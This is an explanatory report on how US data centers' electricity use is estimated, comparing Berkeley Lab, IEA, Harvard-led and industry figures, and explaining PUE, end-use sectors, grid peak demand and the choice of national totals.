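# Data centers' share of US electricity use: how it is measured, how it compares with industry, and what it says about the grid

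## What is being compared: energy, power and sectors

A data center is a building, or part of one, full of computers that store and process information for users elsewhere. Data centers run websites, bank transactions, streaming video and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). They need a lot of electricity, which has made them a political issue in the United States, and most of the debate is about percentages. People who want to calm the debate point out that data centers use only about a twentieth of US electricity, far less than industry does, while people who are worried answer that they account for about half of the recent growth in US electricity use.

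In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy sponsors, estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, reports in *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* that US electricity use rose by 2% in 2025 and that data centers contributed around half of the increase.

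Both can be true because a small user can grow quickly while other users barely grow. Suppose a country uses 4,000 TWh of electricity a year, and data centers use 200 TWh of that (5%). The next year, total use rises by 80 TWh (2%) and data centers' use rises by 40 TWh (20%). Data centers account for half of the growth, but their share of total use rises from 5% to 5.9%.

Shares like these are often misreported. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), plays down the electricity problem partly because data centers will account for less than 10% of the growth in electricity use between 2024 and 2030. That figure is for the whole world, while the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts about 50% for the United States to 2030. Fortune (2026)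 reported that data centers accounted for 17% of the world's growth in 2025, but according to the IEA, 17% is how much data centers' own use grew. That increase was 70 TWh, or roughly 9% of the world's growth of about 800 TWh.

Data centers' share of annual national electricity use, even if correct, is not enough to judge whether a grid is under strain. Strain depends on how much power customers draw in the few hours when supply is tightest, and on where those customers are. The annual share averages over all hours and locations.

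### Energy and power

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is the amount it uses over a period. A server that draws one kilowatt (1,000 watts) uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour and 8,760 kilowatt-hours if it runs for all 8,760 hours of a year. People who work on grids use "demand" or "load" to mean the power that customers draw, and they measure it in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a billion watts). National statistics on electricity use are in terawatt-hours, each equal to a thousand gigawatt-hours.

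A steady demand of 1 GW adds up to 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), over a year. Dividing annual use in terawatt-hours by 8.76 therefore gives average demand in gigawatts. US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average demand of about 22 GW.

| | Average demand | Use in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | about 1 kilowatt | about 8.8 megawatt-hours |
| Nvidia DGX H100, a server with eight AI chips | about 10.2 kilowatts | about 89 megawatt-hours |
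| Site drawing a constant 100 MW | 100 MW | 0.876 TWh |
| All US data centers, 2024 | about 22 GW | 192 TWh |

The power figures for the two servers are measurements and estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which ITIF cites. The annual figures assume that the servers run at that power all year.

The conversion works only for average power. Using it to estimate a project's annual energy use from the size given in a news story is a mistake, because that number is usually a maximum. A data center's interconnection capacity is the most power its owner has asked the grid to be ready to deliver, including a safety margin. Smith and colleagues report that data centers use only around 50% of this capacity on average, but say the figure is not well documented. At that rate, a campus with 1 GW of interconnection capacity would use about 4.4 TWh a year, half of the 8.76 TWh it would use if it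 ran at full capacity all year.

### What a data center is and what in it uses electricity

The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 defines a data center as any facility that mainly holds electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, whether it stands alone or sits inside a larger building, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Hospitals, offices and universities often have server rooms, but some analysts leave these out and count only whole buildings. Cryptocurrency mining uses similar computers, but Smith and colleagues exclude it from their 192 TWh figure.

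The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives typical shares of electricity use in modern data centers worldwide. Servers take around 60%, storage systems about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building also needs cooling, which takes from about 7% of the total at an efficient large site to over 30% at a less efficient small one. The rest goes to lighting, losses in power distribution and the batteries that supply power during an outage until the backup generators start.

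The industry measures this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment alone. Smith and colleagues estimate that the US average was 1.45 in 2024. For every kilowatt-hour that went to computing equipment, another 0.45 went to cooling and power distribution, so overhead was 31% of the total (0.45 ÷ 1.45), or about 60 of 192 TWh. Treating an estimate of "server electricity" as the use of whole data centers therefore gives a figure that is much too low.

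PUE also varies widely around the average. Smith and colleagues estimate a PUE of about 1.15 for sites that serve AI equipment, many of which use liquid cooling. The Congressional Research Service uses a PUE of 2 to illustrate a server room of less than 150 square feet, where half the electricity does not reach the computers. It also cites an industry report that puts cooling alone at 38% to 40% of a data center's electricity use. That share fits a small site much better than it fits the national mix.

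Analysts usually divide data centers into three kinds:

- An enterprise data center belongs to a single organization, such as a bank, an insurer or a government agency, and handles that organization's own computing.
- In a colocation data center, many companies rent space for their own servers, and the landlord provides power, cooling, security and network connections.
- A hyperscale data center is a very large facility for a big cloud or AI company, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. By one industry definition that the Congressional Research Service reports, it has at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet of floor and a power rating above 100 MW, which is roughly what 80,000 US households need.

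The boundaries between kinds of data center are loose. A cloud company may own its hyperscale site or lease it from a developer, and a leased site may be classed as colocation in one dataset and hyperscale in another. Adding up figures for each kind from different sources can therefore count the same building twice.

How much power a data center draws at one location matters more to the grid than who owns it. The load of a hundred server rooms spread across a city is hard to distinguish from that of the buildings around them, but a single hyperscale site can draw as much power as a small city through one connection, and such sites tend to cluster. The IEA contrasts this concentration with electric vehicle charging, which is spread across a whole country.

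### The four end-use sectors

Comparisons with "industry" or "households" rely on the four end-use sectors into which the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) sorts final customers in its official statistics. The residential sector is households. The commercial sector is broadly the service economy, including offices, shops, hospitals and schools, plus federal, state and local government. The industrial sector covers manufacturing, and an archived EIA glossary also places farms there. The transportation sector is mostly electric public transit, such as subways and trains. Charging a car at home counts as residential use because the electricity goes through the household's meter.

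Data centers are part of the commercial sector, according to the EIA's *After more than a decade of little change, U.S. electricity consumption is* (2025). Comparing them with industry therefore sets part of one sector against the whole of another.

The sector figures come from retail sales, meaning electricity that utilities and other suppliers sell to final customers. Some factories generate power for themselves, and the EIA counts this direct use only in its wider measure, total consumption. The line between the commercial and industrial sectors can also vary by utility. According to the notes to the EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), a utility may classify these customers by their line of business or by how much electricity they use. When a utility changes its method or moves a large customer from one class to the other, a sector's reported use can rise or fall even though no customer's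 use has changed.

International sources divide the economy into sectors differently. The IEA often combines homes and commercial premises, including data centers, into a single "buildings" sector, so its buildings figures are not directly comparable with the EIA's commercial ones.

### Why grids have to meet the peak, region by region

Power plants have to supply as much electricity as customers are using at each moment, and batteries and other storage can cover only part of a gap. Balancing authorities, most of which are utilities and some of which are regional grid operators, keep supply and demand matched. According to the Department of Energy's *How it Works*, the frequency of the current drops when supply falls short. If it drops too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which deepens the shortage and can bring down the whole system. Operators prevent this by deliberately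 cutting power to some customers. In February 2021, when extreme cold knocked out many power plants in Texas, the state's grid operator ordered rotating outages over three days.

This balancing happens region by region. The EIA's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016) describes three networks in the Lower 48 states: one east of the Rocky Mountains, one from the Rockies westward and one covering most of Texas. They run largely independently, with limited transfers between them, so spare power plants in Oregon would do almost nothing to relieve a shortage in Virginia. More than 60 US balancing authorities each balance their own area. Seven regional operators serve about two-thirds of the country's load, among them PJM, whose territory covers 13 states and the District of Columbia.

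Planners in each region have to size the system for the highest demand they expect, plus a reserve margin in case a plant fails or the weather is worse than forecast. Demand varies widely over the year. US retail sales were 295 TWh in April 2025 and 408 TWh in July. Dividing by the hours in each month gives an average demand of about 410 GW in April and 548 GW in July, a third more. Households caused most of the increase. Their average demand was about 67% higher in July than in April, compared with 24% for the commercial sector and 8% for the industrial sector. These figures are rough because billing periods do not line up exactly with calendar months. Demand on the hottest July afternoon is also well above the average for the month.

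As a result, the system stands partly idle for most of the year. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, that the highest peaks may come less than once a year on average, during extreme weather. Researchers at the University of Houston estimate that less than half of the system's capacity is in use over the year. The usual measure of how fully the system is used is the load factor, average demand divided by peak demand.

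Customers that use the same amount of electricity in a year can need different amounts of grid capacity if their load factors differ. For example, a data center that draws 100 MW around the clock has a load factor of 100% and uses 0.876 TWh a year. A group of neighborhoods that also averages 100 MW uses the same amount, but if its demand reaches 250 MW on the hottest afternoon, its load factor is 40%. If the grid peaks on that same afternoon, the neighborhoods need two and a half times as much capacity as the data center.

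Data centers do not draw perfectly constant power. The EIA assumes in its long-term projections that server load is essentially constant through the day (*Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock*, 2026). Industry experts told Smith and colleagues, however, that servers answering AI users' requests are busiest when many people are online and much less busy at other times.

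Steady demand is easier to serve per terawatt-hour, but a data center that runs around the clock also draws power during the peak hour. If a region has spare capacity at that hour, the new load can share the cost of existing plants and lines; otherwise, somebody has to build more or use less. Data centers' 5% share of national electricity use doesn't show how much peak demand has grown in particular regions. The part of PJM's territory that covers Virginia serves the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Its summer peak rose 23% between 2019 and 2025, and its winter peak rose 45% between the winters of 2019–20 and 2025–26, according to the EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026).

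### The questions a comparison has to answer

Getting from a quoted share to a judgment about the grid takes several steps, and an error in an early one carries through to the rest. In order, the questions are:

1. How much electricity do data centers use, and how wide is the uncertainty?
2. Which national total should that figure be a share of: retail sales, total consumption or net generation, the electricity that leaves power plants?
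3. How do data centers compare with industry and the other sectors, once it is clear which sector's figures already include them?
4. How much of the growth in electricity use comes from data centers, and over which years?
5. What do forecasts of their future share assume about chips, buildings and everyone else's use?
6. How much do data centers add to demand in the hours when the grid is at its peak?
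7. In which states and regions does that demand fall?
8. How much new generating capacity does it call for, after allowing for reserves, for plants that cannot always run and for data centers that can cut back when power is short?

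## Estimating how much electricity data centers use

No official statistic gives the electricity use of US data centers. A large site has its own meter, but when its utility reports to the EIA, it combines the site's purchases with those of other customers in the same class, usually commercial. A server room inside a hospital or a bank shares a meter with the rest of the building. Operators rarely publish figures for individual sites. Every national total is therefore an estimate, including Smith and colleagues' 192 TWh for 2024, and serious estimates for the same year can differ by 30 TWh.

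Analysts estimate data centers' electricity use by counting either servers or buildings. In the first method, they estimate how many servers are running in the country and how much power an average one draws. In the second, they list data centers, add up their electrical capacity and multiply the total by the fraction they think operators use over a year. The first method covers servers in any location, but the counts come from market research firms that have to guess at part of the market. Counting buildings shows where the load is, but it leaves out any site missing from the list, and the estimate is proportional to the assumed fraction.

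### Berkeley Lab's method, from shipments to terawatt-hours

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the best-documented count of machines. The June 2026 edition by Smith and colleagues keeps the method of the lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) but replaces most of the inputs on AI equipment.

Smith and colleagues begin with data on server shipments, which they buy from IDC, a market research firm. They use data from a rival firm, Omdia, for extra detail and as a check. IDC puts shipments at 5.9 million servers in 2024. To estimate how many AI servers were shipped, the researchers also need the number of accelerators, the chips that do the parallel arithmetic, which was just over seven million in 2024. About 73% were graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, and 27% were custom chips that companies such as Google and Meta design for their own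 use. The researchers divide the GPUs among servers that hold two, four or eight of them, and assume six custom chips per server. This gives an estimate of more than 1.5 million AI servers shipped in 2024.

Next they estimate the installed base, the number of servers still running. For each year, they add new shipments and subtract the servers that shipped one service life earlier, assuming a life of 5 years for servers with AI chips and 5.7 years for others. By this count, 30.9 million servers were running in US data centers in 2024, up from 16.3 million in 2018, and 4.2 million of them held AI chips.

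The hardest step is the average power of each server. The number on a specification sheet, the rated power, is the most that every component could draw at the same instant, and servers rarely get close to it. Tests that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collected found that servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips averaged 74% of rated power while they trained AI models. The researchers chose 70% for the model, because some real work is lighter. This is the operating power. A server that is switched on but has nothing to do still draws idle power, which they set at 20% of rated power for AI servers. Utilization is the server's average computing intensity over the year as a share of its maximum. With those inputs:

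Average power = (operating power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

One example is a server with eight H100 chips and a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) that does inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer users' requests. For such a server, Smith and colleagues assume 20% idle power and utilization that reaches 20% by 2030 in their main case. In a test case, they raise both to 30%.

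| | 20% idle power, 20% utilization | 30% idle power, 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Operating power (70% of 10.2 kW) | 7.14 kW | 7.14 kW |
| Idle power | 2.04 kW | 3.06 kW |
| Operating power × utilization | 1.43 kW | 2.14 kW |
| Idle power × (1 − utilization) | 1.63 kW | 2.14 kW |
| Average power | 3.06 kW | 4.28 kW |
| Use in a year (× 8,760 hours) | 26.8 MWh | 37.5 MWh |
| Including cooling and other overhead (× 1.145) | 30.7 MWh | 43.0 MWh |

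Changing two inputs by ten percentage points each raises the server's estimated electricity use by 40%. Nobody has the measurements to determine which column is more accurate. In the left-hand column, the server uses more than half of its electricity while idle, so the assumption about idling affects the estimate more than the chips' power at full load does.

A common mistake is to multiply rated power by the hours in a year, which gives 89 MWh for this server, more than three times the left-hand result. That would be too high even for a server that trains AI models. Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilization for training, which gives an average of 6.12 kW, or about 54 MWh a year. To get one figure for all AI servers, they weight training and inference by their shares of AI server power, using about 35% for training in 2024.

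Most installed servers are still ordinary ones, and the same arithmetic applies to them with different inputs. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the power of a typical two-processor server in 2023 at 600 watts at full load and 36% of that, 216 watts, when idle. The server averages about 400 watts at about 49% utilization, the assumption for hyperscale sites, and about 280 watts at about 17%, the assumption for a company's own small data center. A server at the small site therefore uses about 70% as much electricity as one at a hyperscale site but does only about a third as much computing.

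The 600-watt figure was a judgment too. Industry analysts had suggested 1,000 watts or more, and servers in one benchmark database averaged around 750. The researchers chose a lower number because the servers in that database had about three times as many processor cores as those data centers typically buy.

Smith and colleagues then add storage systems and network equipment that are separate from the servers. They kept the 2024 assumptions for these after finding that Omdia's split between servers, storage and networking was very similar. Networking used 4.5% of all data center electricity in 2024, or about 9 TWh.

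The last step is to multiply by PUE, which brings in cooling and losses in power distribution. The full calculation is:

Total use = sum over all equipment of (installed base × average power × 8,760 hours) × PUE

The researchers use a separate PUE for each type of data center, so the worked example uses 1.145, their 2024 average for sites with AI equipment, instead of the national average of 1.45. Applying the national average to an AI server would overstate its electricity use by about 27%.

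### The results for 2024 and 2025

Computing equipment took about 132 TWh of the 192 TWh (4.7% of US use) that the method gives for 2024.

Smith and colleagues estimate in their main case that data centers' electricity use grew 22% from 2024 to 2025, to about 234 TWh. The 2025 figure is partly a projection, because their shipment data cover only the first three quarters of that year, and they treat 2024 as the last historical year. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* cites an EIA figure of 4,195 TWh for total US electricity use in 2025, which would put data centers' share at 5.6%.

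Each new edition also revises the estimates for earlier years, so a growth rate is reliable only if both years come from the same edition. The Congressional Research Service gives the 2024 edition's figure for 2023, which is 176 TWh, or 4.4% of US electricity use. The 2026 edition estimates 192 TWh for 2024 and growth of 14% from 2023, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023. Comparing the new 192 TWh with the old 176 TWh gives growth of only 9%. The researchers revised the earlier estimates mainly because IDC lowered its count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 and because they now assume that inference servers use less power.

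### The weakest inputs

The number of AI chips is uncertain even for past years. IDC estimates the revenue from chip sales and divides it by a modeled average price to get the number of chips. Custom chips are harder to count because the companies that use them rarely disclose how many they install. IDC estimates only a worldwide total for these chips and uses it as the US total, although Google, for example, sells computing time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Smith and colleagues found no data to correct for this, so their main case assumes every custom chip is in the United States.

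The resulting error is probably small for 2024. About 1.9 million custom chips shipped that year, enough for some 315,000 servers. Smith and colleagues estimate that such servers draw 950 watts on average, so together they would use roughly 3 TWh a year, including overhead. The error could grow quickly because shipments and the power each chip draws are both rising.

Forecasts of chip shipments change much more than counts of past shipments. Newer releases of the market data cut the number of AI chips expected to ship in 2030 by as much as half but raised expected revenue, because the industry is moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. These revisions affect projections more than the 2024 figure, but they also affect the projected part of the 2025 figure.

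The evidence for inference utilization is even weaker. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumed 40% in its 2024 report. Industry experts then told the researchers that operators buy enough servers for peak demand and leave many of them lightly used at other times, so the 2026 edition uses about half the 2024 figure. Several experts agreed, but none supplied data that the researchers could verify. At 40% utilization and 20% idle power, the example server would average 4.08 kW, so the new assumption alone cut its estimated use by a quarter.

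Idle power is also disputed. The 20% figure comes from a test at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in which a server with eight H100 chips drew about 18% of its rated power when idle. Industry experts suggested to Smith and colleagues that the real figure could reach 50% in commercial AI data centers, because operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported 20%, but could not say whether it holds once customers change the settings. At 50% idle power and 20% utilization, the example server would average 5.5 kW, 80% more than in the main case.

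The service life of AI servers is a smaller source of uncertainty. Some people in the industry report that AI chips last only one to three years in heavy use, while others run them for well over five. If servers wear out sooner, fewer old ones are still drawing power, so the estimated total is lower.

Smith and colleagues are more confident in their values for PUE and operating power, for which they have measurements or detailed simulations. They publish a single number for 2024 and a range only for future years, up to 2030, but the lack of a range for 2024 doesn't mean that estimate is precise. The estimates they collected from banks, consultancies and research institutes put US data centers' electricity use at roughly 150 to 200 TWh in 2023. Their own revised figure for that year, about 168 TWh, is within that range, but the true value is still quite uncertain.

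### The IEA's version of the same method

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that US data centers used 183 TWh in 2024 and 224 TWh in 2025, a 22% increase. Berkeley Lab's estimates give the same growth rate.

The agreement between the IEA and Berkeley Lab estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy because they are not independent. The IEA uses the approach that Berkeley Lab developed, relies on IDC's shipment data as its central input, and takes many of its assumptions about server lifetimes, idle power and utilization from the lab's 2024 report. An error in IDC's shipment data would therefore push both estimates in the same direction.

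For 2024, the IEA estimates 139 TWh for computing equipment and a US PUE of 1.32, while Berkeley Lab estimates 132 TWh and 1.45. The IEA's higher computing use and lower overhead partly offset each other in the totals, but combining computing use from one source with PUE from the other gives either about 174 or about 202 TWh for the same year.

### Counting buildings

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, started with individual buildings instead. The Harvard-led team needed each site's location to work out which power plants supply data centers and how much carbon dioxide they emit.

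The researchers bought a list of 675 US hyperscale data centers from Baxtel, a company that tracks the industry. They matched the addresses to building outlines in OpenStreetMap and checked satellite and aerial images for signs of a hyperscale site, such as large uniform buildings and visible electrical equipment. They kept the 403 sites whose floor area they could confirm. The list gave the electrical capacity of 397 of these, and the researchers predicted the other six from floor area, climate and region. Leaving those six out changes the total by only about 1%.

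For each site they then calculated:

Use in a year = electrical capacity × 8,760 hours × load coefficient

The load coefficient is the share of its full electrical capacity that a site draws on average. The 403 sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, or about 16 GW in total, and would use about 141 TWh a year at full power. The central coefficient of 0.58 gives 82 TWh for May 2024 to April 2025, or 1.8% of US electricity use. The researchers also tried coefficients of 0.48, 0.663 and 0.70, which gave 68, 93 and 99 TWh.

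Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from this coefficient, since each change of 0.1 moves the total by 14 TWh. Guidi and colleagues took 0.58 from engineering models of data center power use and checked it with a separate calculation from regional PUE values, which gave 0.59. Both figures are estimates, and the second depends on how much spare capacity the researchers assume designers build in. If they assume less, it rises to 0.64.

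The 0.663 case repeats a mistake other analysts have made, which the researchers kept so that readers could compare results with earlier work. It applies the average utilization of a hyperscale server, including idle power, to the capacity of a whole building. A building uses a smaller share of its capacity than its servers do, because designers size its electrical system for the hottest day, with a safety margin and room for more servers. According to Guidi and colleagues, this overstates a site's average load by about 9 to 18 percentage points of its capacity.

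The 82 TWh covers only some hyperscale data centers, so it is not an alternative to Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh. Guidi and colleagues compared it with about 120 TWh for all US hyperscale sites, which they derived from an IEA total of roughly 200 TWh and a hyperscale share of about 60%. On that basis, the sites they studied account for 68% of hyperscale electricity use. With the IEA's newer figure of 183 TWh for 2024, the hyperscale total falls to about 110 TWh and their share rises to about 75%.

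The study also defines "hyperscale" loosely. It includes sites with capacities in the tens of megawatts, and the median is 36 MW, so many of them would not meet the industry definition that requires more than 100 MW. Comparing hyperscale totals from two sources therefore requires checking their definitions first. Guidi and colleagues also break their total down by state, which is not possible from machine counts without further assumptions.

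Other organizations use capacity data to estimate the whole sector. *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), a think tank, that US data centers use 256 TWh a year, or 6% of US electricity. According to the news aggregator Feedbagel's *AI-driven data centers now consume 6% of US electricity, sparking infrastructure concerns*, the IDCA puts US data center demand at 29.2 GW. Using 29.2 GW for all 8,760 hours of the year gives 256 TWh. The annual estimate is therefore right only if 29.2 GW is average demand, and too high if that figure includes capacity that operators do not use around the clock.

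The IDCA's 29.2 GW is plausible as an average. The IEA's 224 TWh is equivalent to an average of 25.6 GW and Berkeley Lab's 234 TWh to 26.7 GW, while the IEA puts the installed capacity of US data centers at 52 GW in 2025. The IDCA's figures for other countries are further from the IEA's. For example, it puts China at 74.4 TWh, against the IEA's 117 TWh for 2025. Chinese operators disclose even less than American ones, so that gap is little help in judging which organization is closer on the United States, but it is a reason not to treat the IDCA's number as a measurement.

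BloombergNEF, a research firm that keeps a database of operating data centers, estimates that data centers use 5.9% of US electricity. That would be about 248 TWh of the 2025 total of 4,195 TWh.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | Method | Period | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Servers × average power × PUE | 2024 | All data centers, no cryptocurrency mining | 192 TWh, 4.7% |
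| Smith and colleagues | Same, partly projected | 2025 | Same | About 234 TWh, 5.6% |
| IEA | Servers × average power × PUE | 2024 | All data centers | 183 TWh, 4.5% |
| IEA | Same | 2025 | Same | 224 TWh, 5.3% |
| Guidi and colleagues | Site capacity × hours × load coefficient | May 2024 to April 2025 | 403 hyperscale sites, no cryptocurrency mining | 82 TWh (68 to 99), 1.8% |
| IDCA, as reported by Storrow | Power demand × hours | Published July 2026 | US data centers | 256 TWh, 6% |
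| BloombergNEF | Capacity data | Current share | US data centers | 5.9% |

The 2025 shares for Smith and colleagues and the IEA are their estimates of 234 and 224 TWh, respectively, divided by the EIA's national total of 4,195 TWh. The IEA's 2024 share is based on a national total of about 4,085 TWh, inferred from Berkeley Lab's 4.7% share.

Estimates of data centers' electricity use differ more because they cover different years than because they use different methods. Berkeley Lab's estimate rises by 42 TWh from 2024 to 2025, more than the 32 TWh gap between the lowest and highest totals for the whole sector in the later period. People who quote 4.7% and 6% as rival estimates are mostly comparing different years. For 2025, a fair summary is that data centers used 5% to 6% of US electricity. The two estimates based on counting machines fall toward the middle of that range, and those based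 on capacity are at the top.

Counts of shipments include servers in small rooms in offices, hospitals and universities, while lists of sites usually don't. Companies' internal data centers fell from more than 60% of server electricity in 2014 to nearly 10% in 2023, according to Guidi and colleagues, who cite the laboratory's 2024 report. Leaving out a tenth of server electricity would still lower the 2024 total by around 20 TWh, and probably more, since small rooms need more cooling per server. This omission should make capacity-based estimates lower than machine counts, but the IDCA and BloombergNEF figures are higher, so something else must more than offset it.

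Estimates may differ partly because they assume different utilization rates. With the IEA's figure of 52 GW of installed US capacity, changing the assumed average utilization by five percentage points changes the annual total by about 23 TWh, roughly the gap between Berkeley Lab's 2025 figure and the IDCA's. Analysts can also use "capacity" to mean the equipment already installed, the most the building can supply, or the most the owner has asked the grid to deliver. A utilization rate suited to one of these definitions will give a wrong total if applied to another.

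The other candidate is cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues and Guidi and colleagues both exclude. A commercial list of large computing sites may include some mines, especially now that several mining companies are converting their sites to AI.

The EIA's 2024 analysis, *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations*, estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity in 2023, or roughly 24 to 92 TWh. The range is wide because the EIA worked partly from the worldwide computing power of the Bitcoin network and partly from the capacity of known US sites. *The environmental burden of the United States' bitcoin mining boom*, a 2025 paper by Gianluca Guidi and others in *Nature Communications*, estimated that the 34 largest US mines used 32.3 TWh between mid-2022 and mid-2023.

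Adding the EIA's range for mining to Berkeley Lab's figure would put data centers and mining together at about 5% to 7% of US electricity use in 2024, if mining was as large that year as in 2023. Mining should be left out of an estimate of what AI and cloud computing use, but an estimate of how much large computing loads add to a grid should include it and say so in the label.

### The 7% credited to the IEA

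Some articles put data centers' share of US electricity use at 7%. For example, The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* attributes that figure to the IEA's *Global Energy Review*.

The IEA text on electricity demand in 2025 does not give the 7% share that appears in The Deep Dive's article. The 17% growth in data center use that the article also mentions is a worldwide figure. For the United States, the IEA's annual totals imply 22%. The article also puts growth in total US use at 2.1%, not 2%. The 2.1% matches a separate IEA text, *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, so the writer may have combined several IEA documents.

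The IEA's own estimate of US data center use, from *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, is 224 TWh, or 5.3% of 4,195 TWh. A 7% share would be about 294 TWh, which is 70 TWh more than the IEA's estimate and well above even the IDCA's. The IEA's growth figures also fit the lower share. Its estimate of US data center use rose by 41 TWh in 2025, while 2% growth on a total of about 4,100 TWh is 82 TWh. Data centers therefore accounted for half of the growth, as the agency reported.

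A writer citing the IEA for a current share should therefore say "about 5%", explain that this is the agency's estimate divided by the EIA's total, and leave out the 7%.

### The EIA's attempts to measure it

Better estimates would need data from the operators, which the EIA has found hard to get. In an early pilot, it contacted 50 data centers and received nine replies, too few to support a national figure.

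In March 2026 the EIA (2026) launched three new pilot surveys of data centers. It sent web questionnaires to companies in Texas and Washington state and arranged in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies across the three areas and asked each to report on at least one data center. The questions cover energy sources, electricity use, the site, its servers and its cooling.

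These pilots are meant to find out which questions companies can answer well, and they will not produce a national total. In an April 9 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA administrator Tristan Abbey explained that answers are voluntary and that the results will not be official government statistics (EIA, 2026). Each company answers only some of the questions, to reduce the burden on it. Abbey planned to run a second set of pilots in at least three more states and to complete both sets by September 30, 2026.

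Warren asked for a mandatory annual survey. Abbey replied that the EIA plans to develop one after evaluating the pilots, but he gave no start date. He said the survey must first go through public notice and comment under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal data collection. In the Senate, the Clean Cloud Act of 2025 would authorize the EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency to collect data on annual electricity use from data centers and cryptocurrency mines, according to the Congressional Research Service, which described the bill as referred to committee.

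Data from a mandatory survey could replace several assumptions in Berkeley Lab's method. The pilots cover PUE, server metrics and annual electricity use, as well as the power that sites generate for themselves, which retail sales figures leave out. The pilots are due to end in September 2026 and the comment process comes after that, so the first national results could not arrive before 2027.

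## Choosing the national total to divide by

The EIA publishes three national totals that writers use as "US electricity": net generation, total consumption and retail sales. In 2025 the largest exceeded the smallest by 372 TWh, more than Berkeley Lab's figure of 234 TWh for all US data centers that year. Dividing the 234 TWh by each total gives shares from 5.3% to 5.8%. That spread is smaller than the uncertainty in the 234 TWh figure, but switching totals from one year to the next can distort a trend.

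### From the power plant to the customer

According to the EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, net generation is what power plants produce minus what they use to run themselves. Total consumption is retail sales plus direct use, the power that customers generate for themselves. The EIA's August 2026 figures for 2025 connect the three totals:

| Step | TWh in 2025 |
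|---|---|
| Net generation | 4,430 |
| Plus net imports, mostly a matter of trade with Canada | 12 |
| Minus losses and unaccounted for | 247 |
| **Total consumption** | **4,195** |
| Minus direct use | 137 |
| **Retail sales** | **4,058** |

Electricity trade barely affects the result because net imports are small. In 2024 the United States imported 33 TWh and exported 19 TWh, according to the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025).

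Losses matter much more. Wires and transformers turn some electricity into heat on the way to customers, and the "losses" line was about 5.6% of supply in 2025. Nobody meters these losses nationally, so the EIA adds generation and imports, then subtracts exports and all the electricity it can trace to a user. The remainder, which it reports as losses, also includes estimation errors and mismatches between billing periods and calendar months.

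Because of that remainder, generation and sales can grow at different rates. Peterson (2026) reported in *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* that net generation rose 2.8% in 2025. Retail sales rose 2.1% that year. Trade and direct use hardly changed, so most of the difference went into losses and unaccounted-for electricity.

Direct use was 3.3% of total consumption in 2025, according to the EIA's *Use of electricity*. Most of it happens at factories, such as paper and lumber mills that produce heat and electricity together. Direct use also includes some power that a plant passes to a neighboring site, if the EIA has no revenue data for the transfer.

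Net generation figures differ in which plants they cover. The total of 4,430 TWh covers plants of at least one megawatt in every sector, but the electric power sector, whose main business is selling electricity, produced 4,275 TWh of it. The November edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) gives both versions on the same page, with a 2026 forecast of almost 4,390 TWh for the power sector in the text and 4,539 TWh for all plants in the table.

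pv magazine USA (2026) used a larger figure for 2025, 4,522 TWh, which matches the all-plant total plus the EIA's estimate of 93 TWh from small solar systems, mostly on rooftops. Much of the power that rooftop panels supply to their own buildings is missing from the three main totals. Adding all 93 TWh to total consumption would lower data centers' share only from 5.6% to 5.5%.

### Which total suits which question

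| Total for 2025 | TWh | Share for 234 TWh | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net generation | 4,430 | 5.3% | Questions about power plants, fuel and emissions |
| Total consumption | 4,195 | 5.6% | Data centers' share of US electricity use |
| Retail sales | 4,058 | 5.8% | Comparisons with households, industry and other sectors |

Total consumption is the best choice for a general statement about electricity use. Like an estimate based on counting servers, it measures electricity where customers use it and includes power they generate on site.

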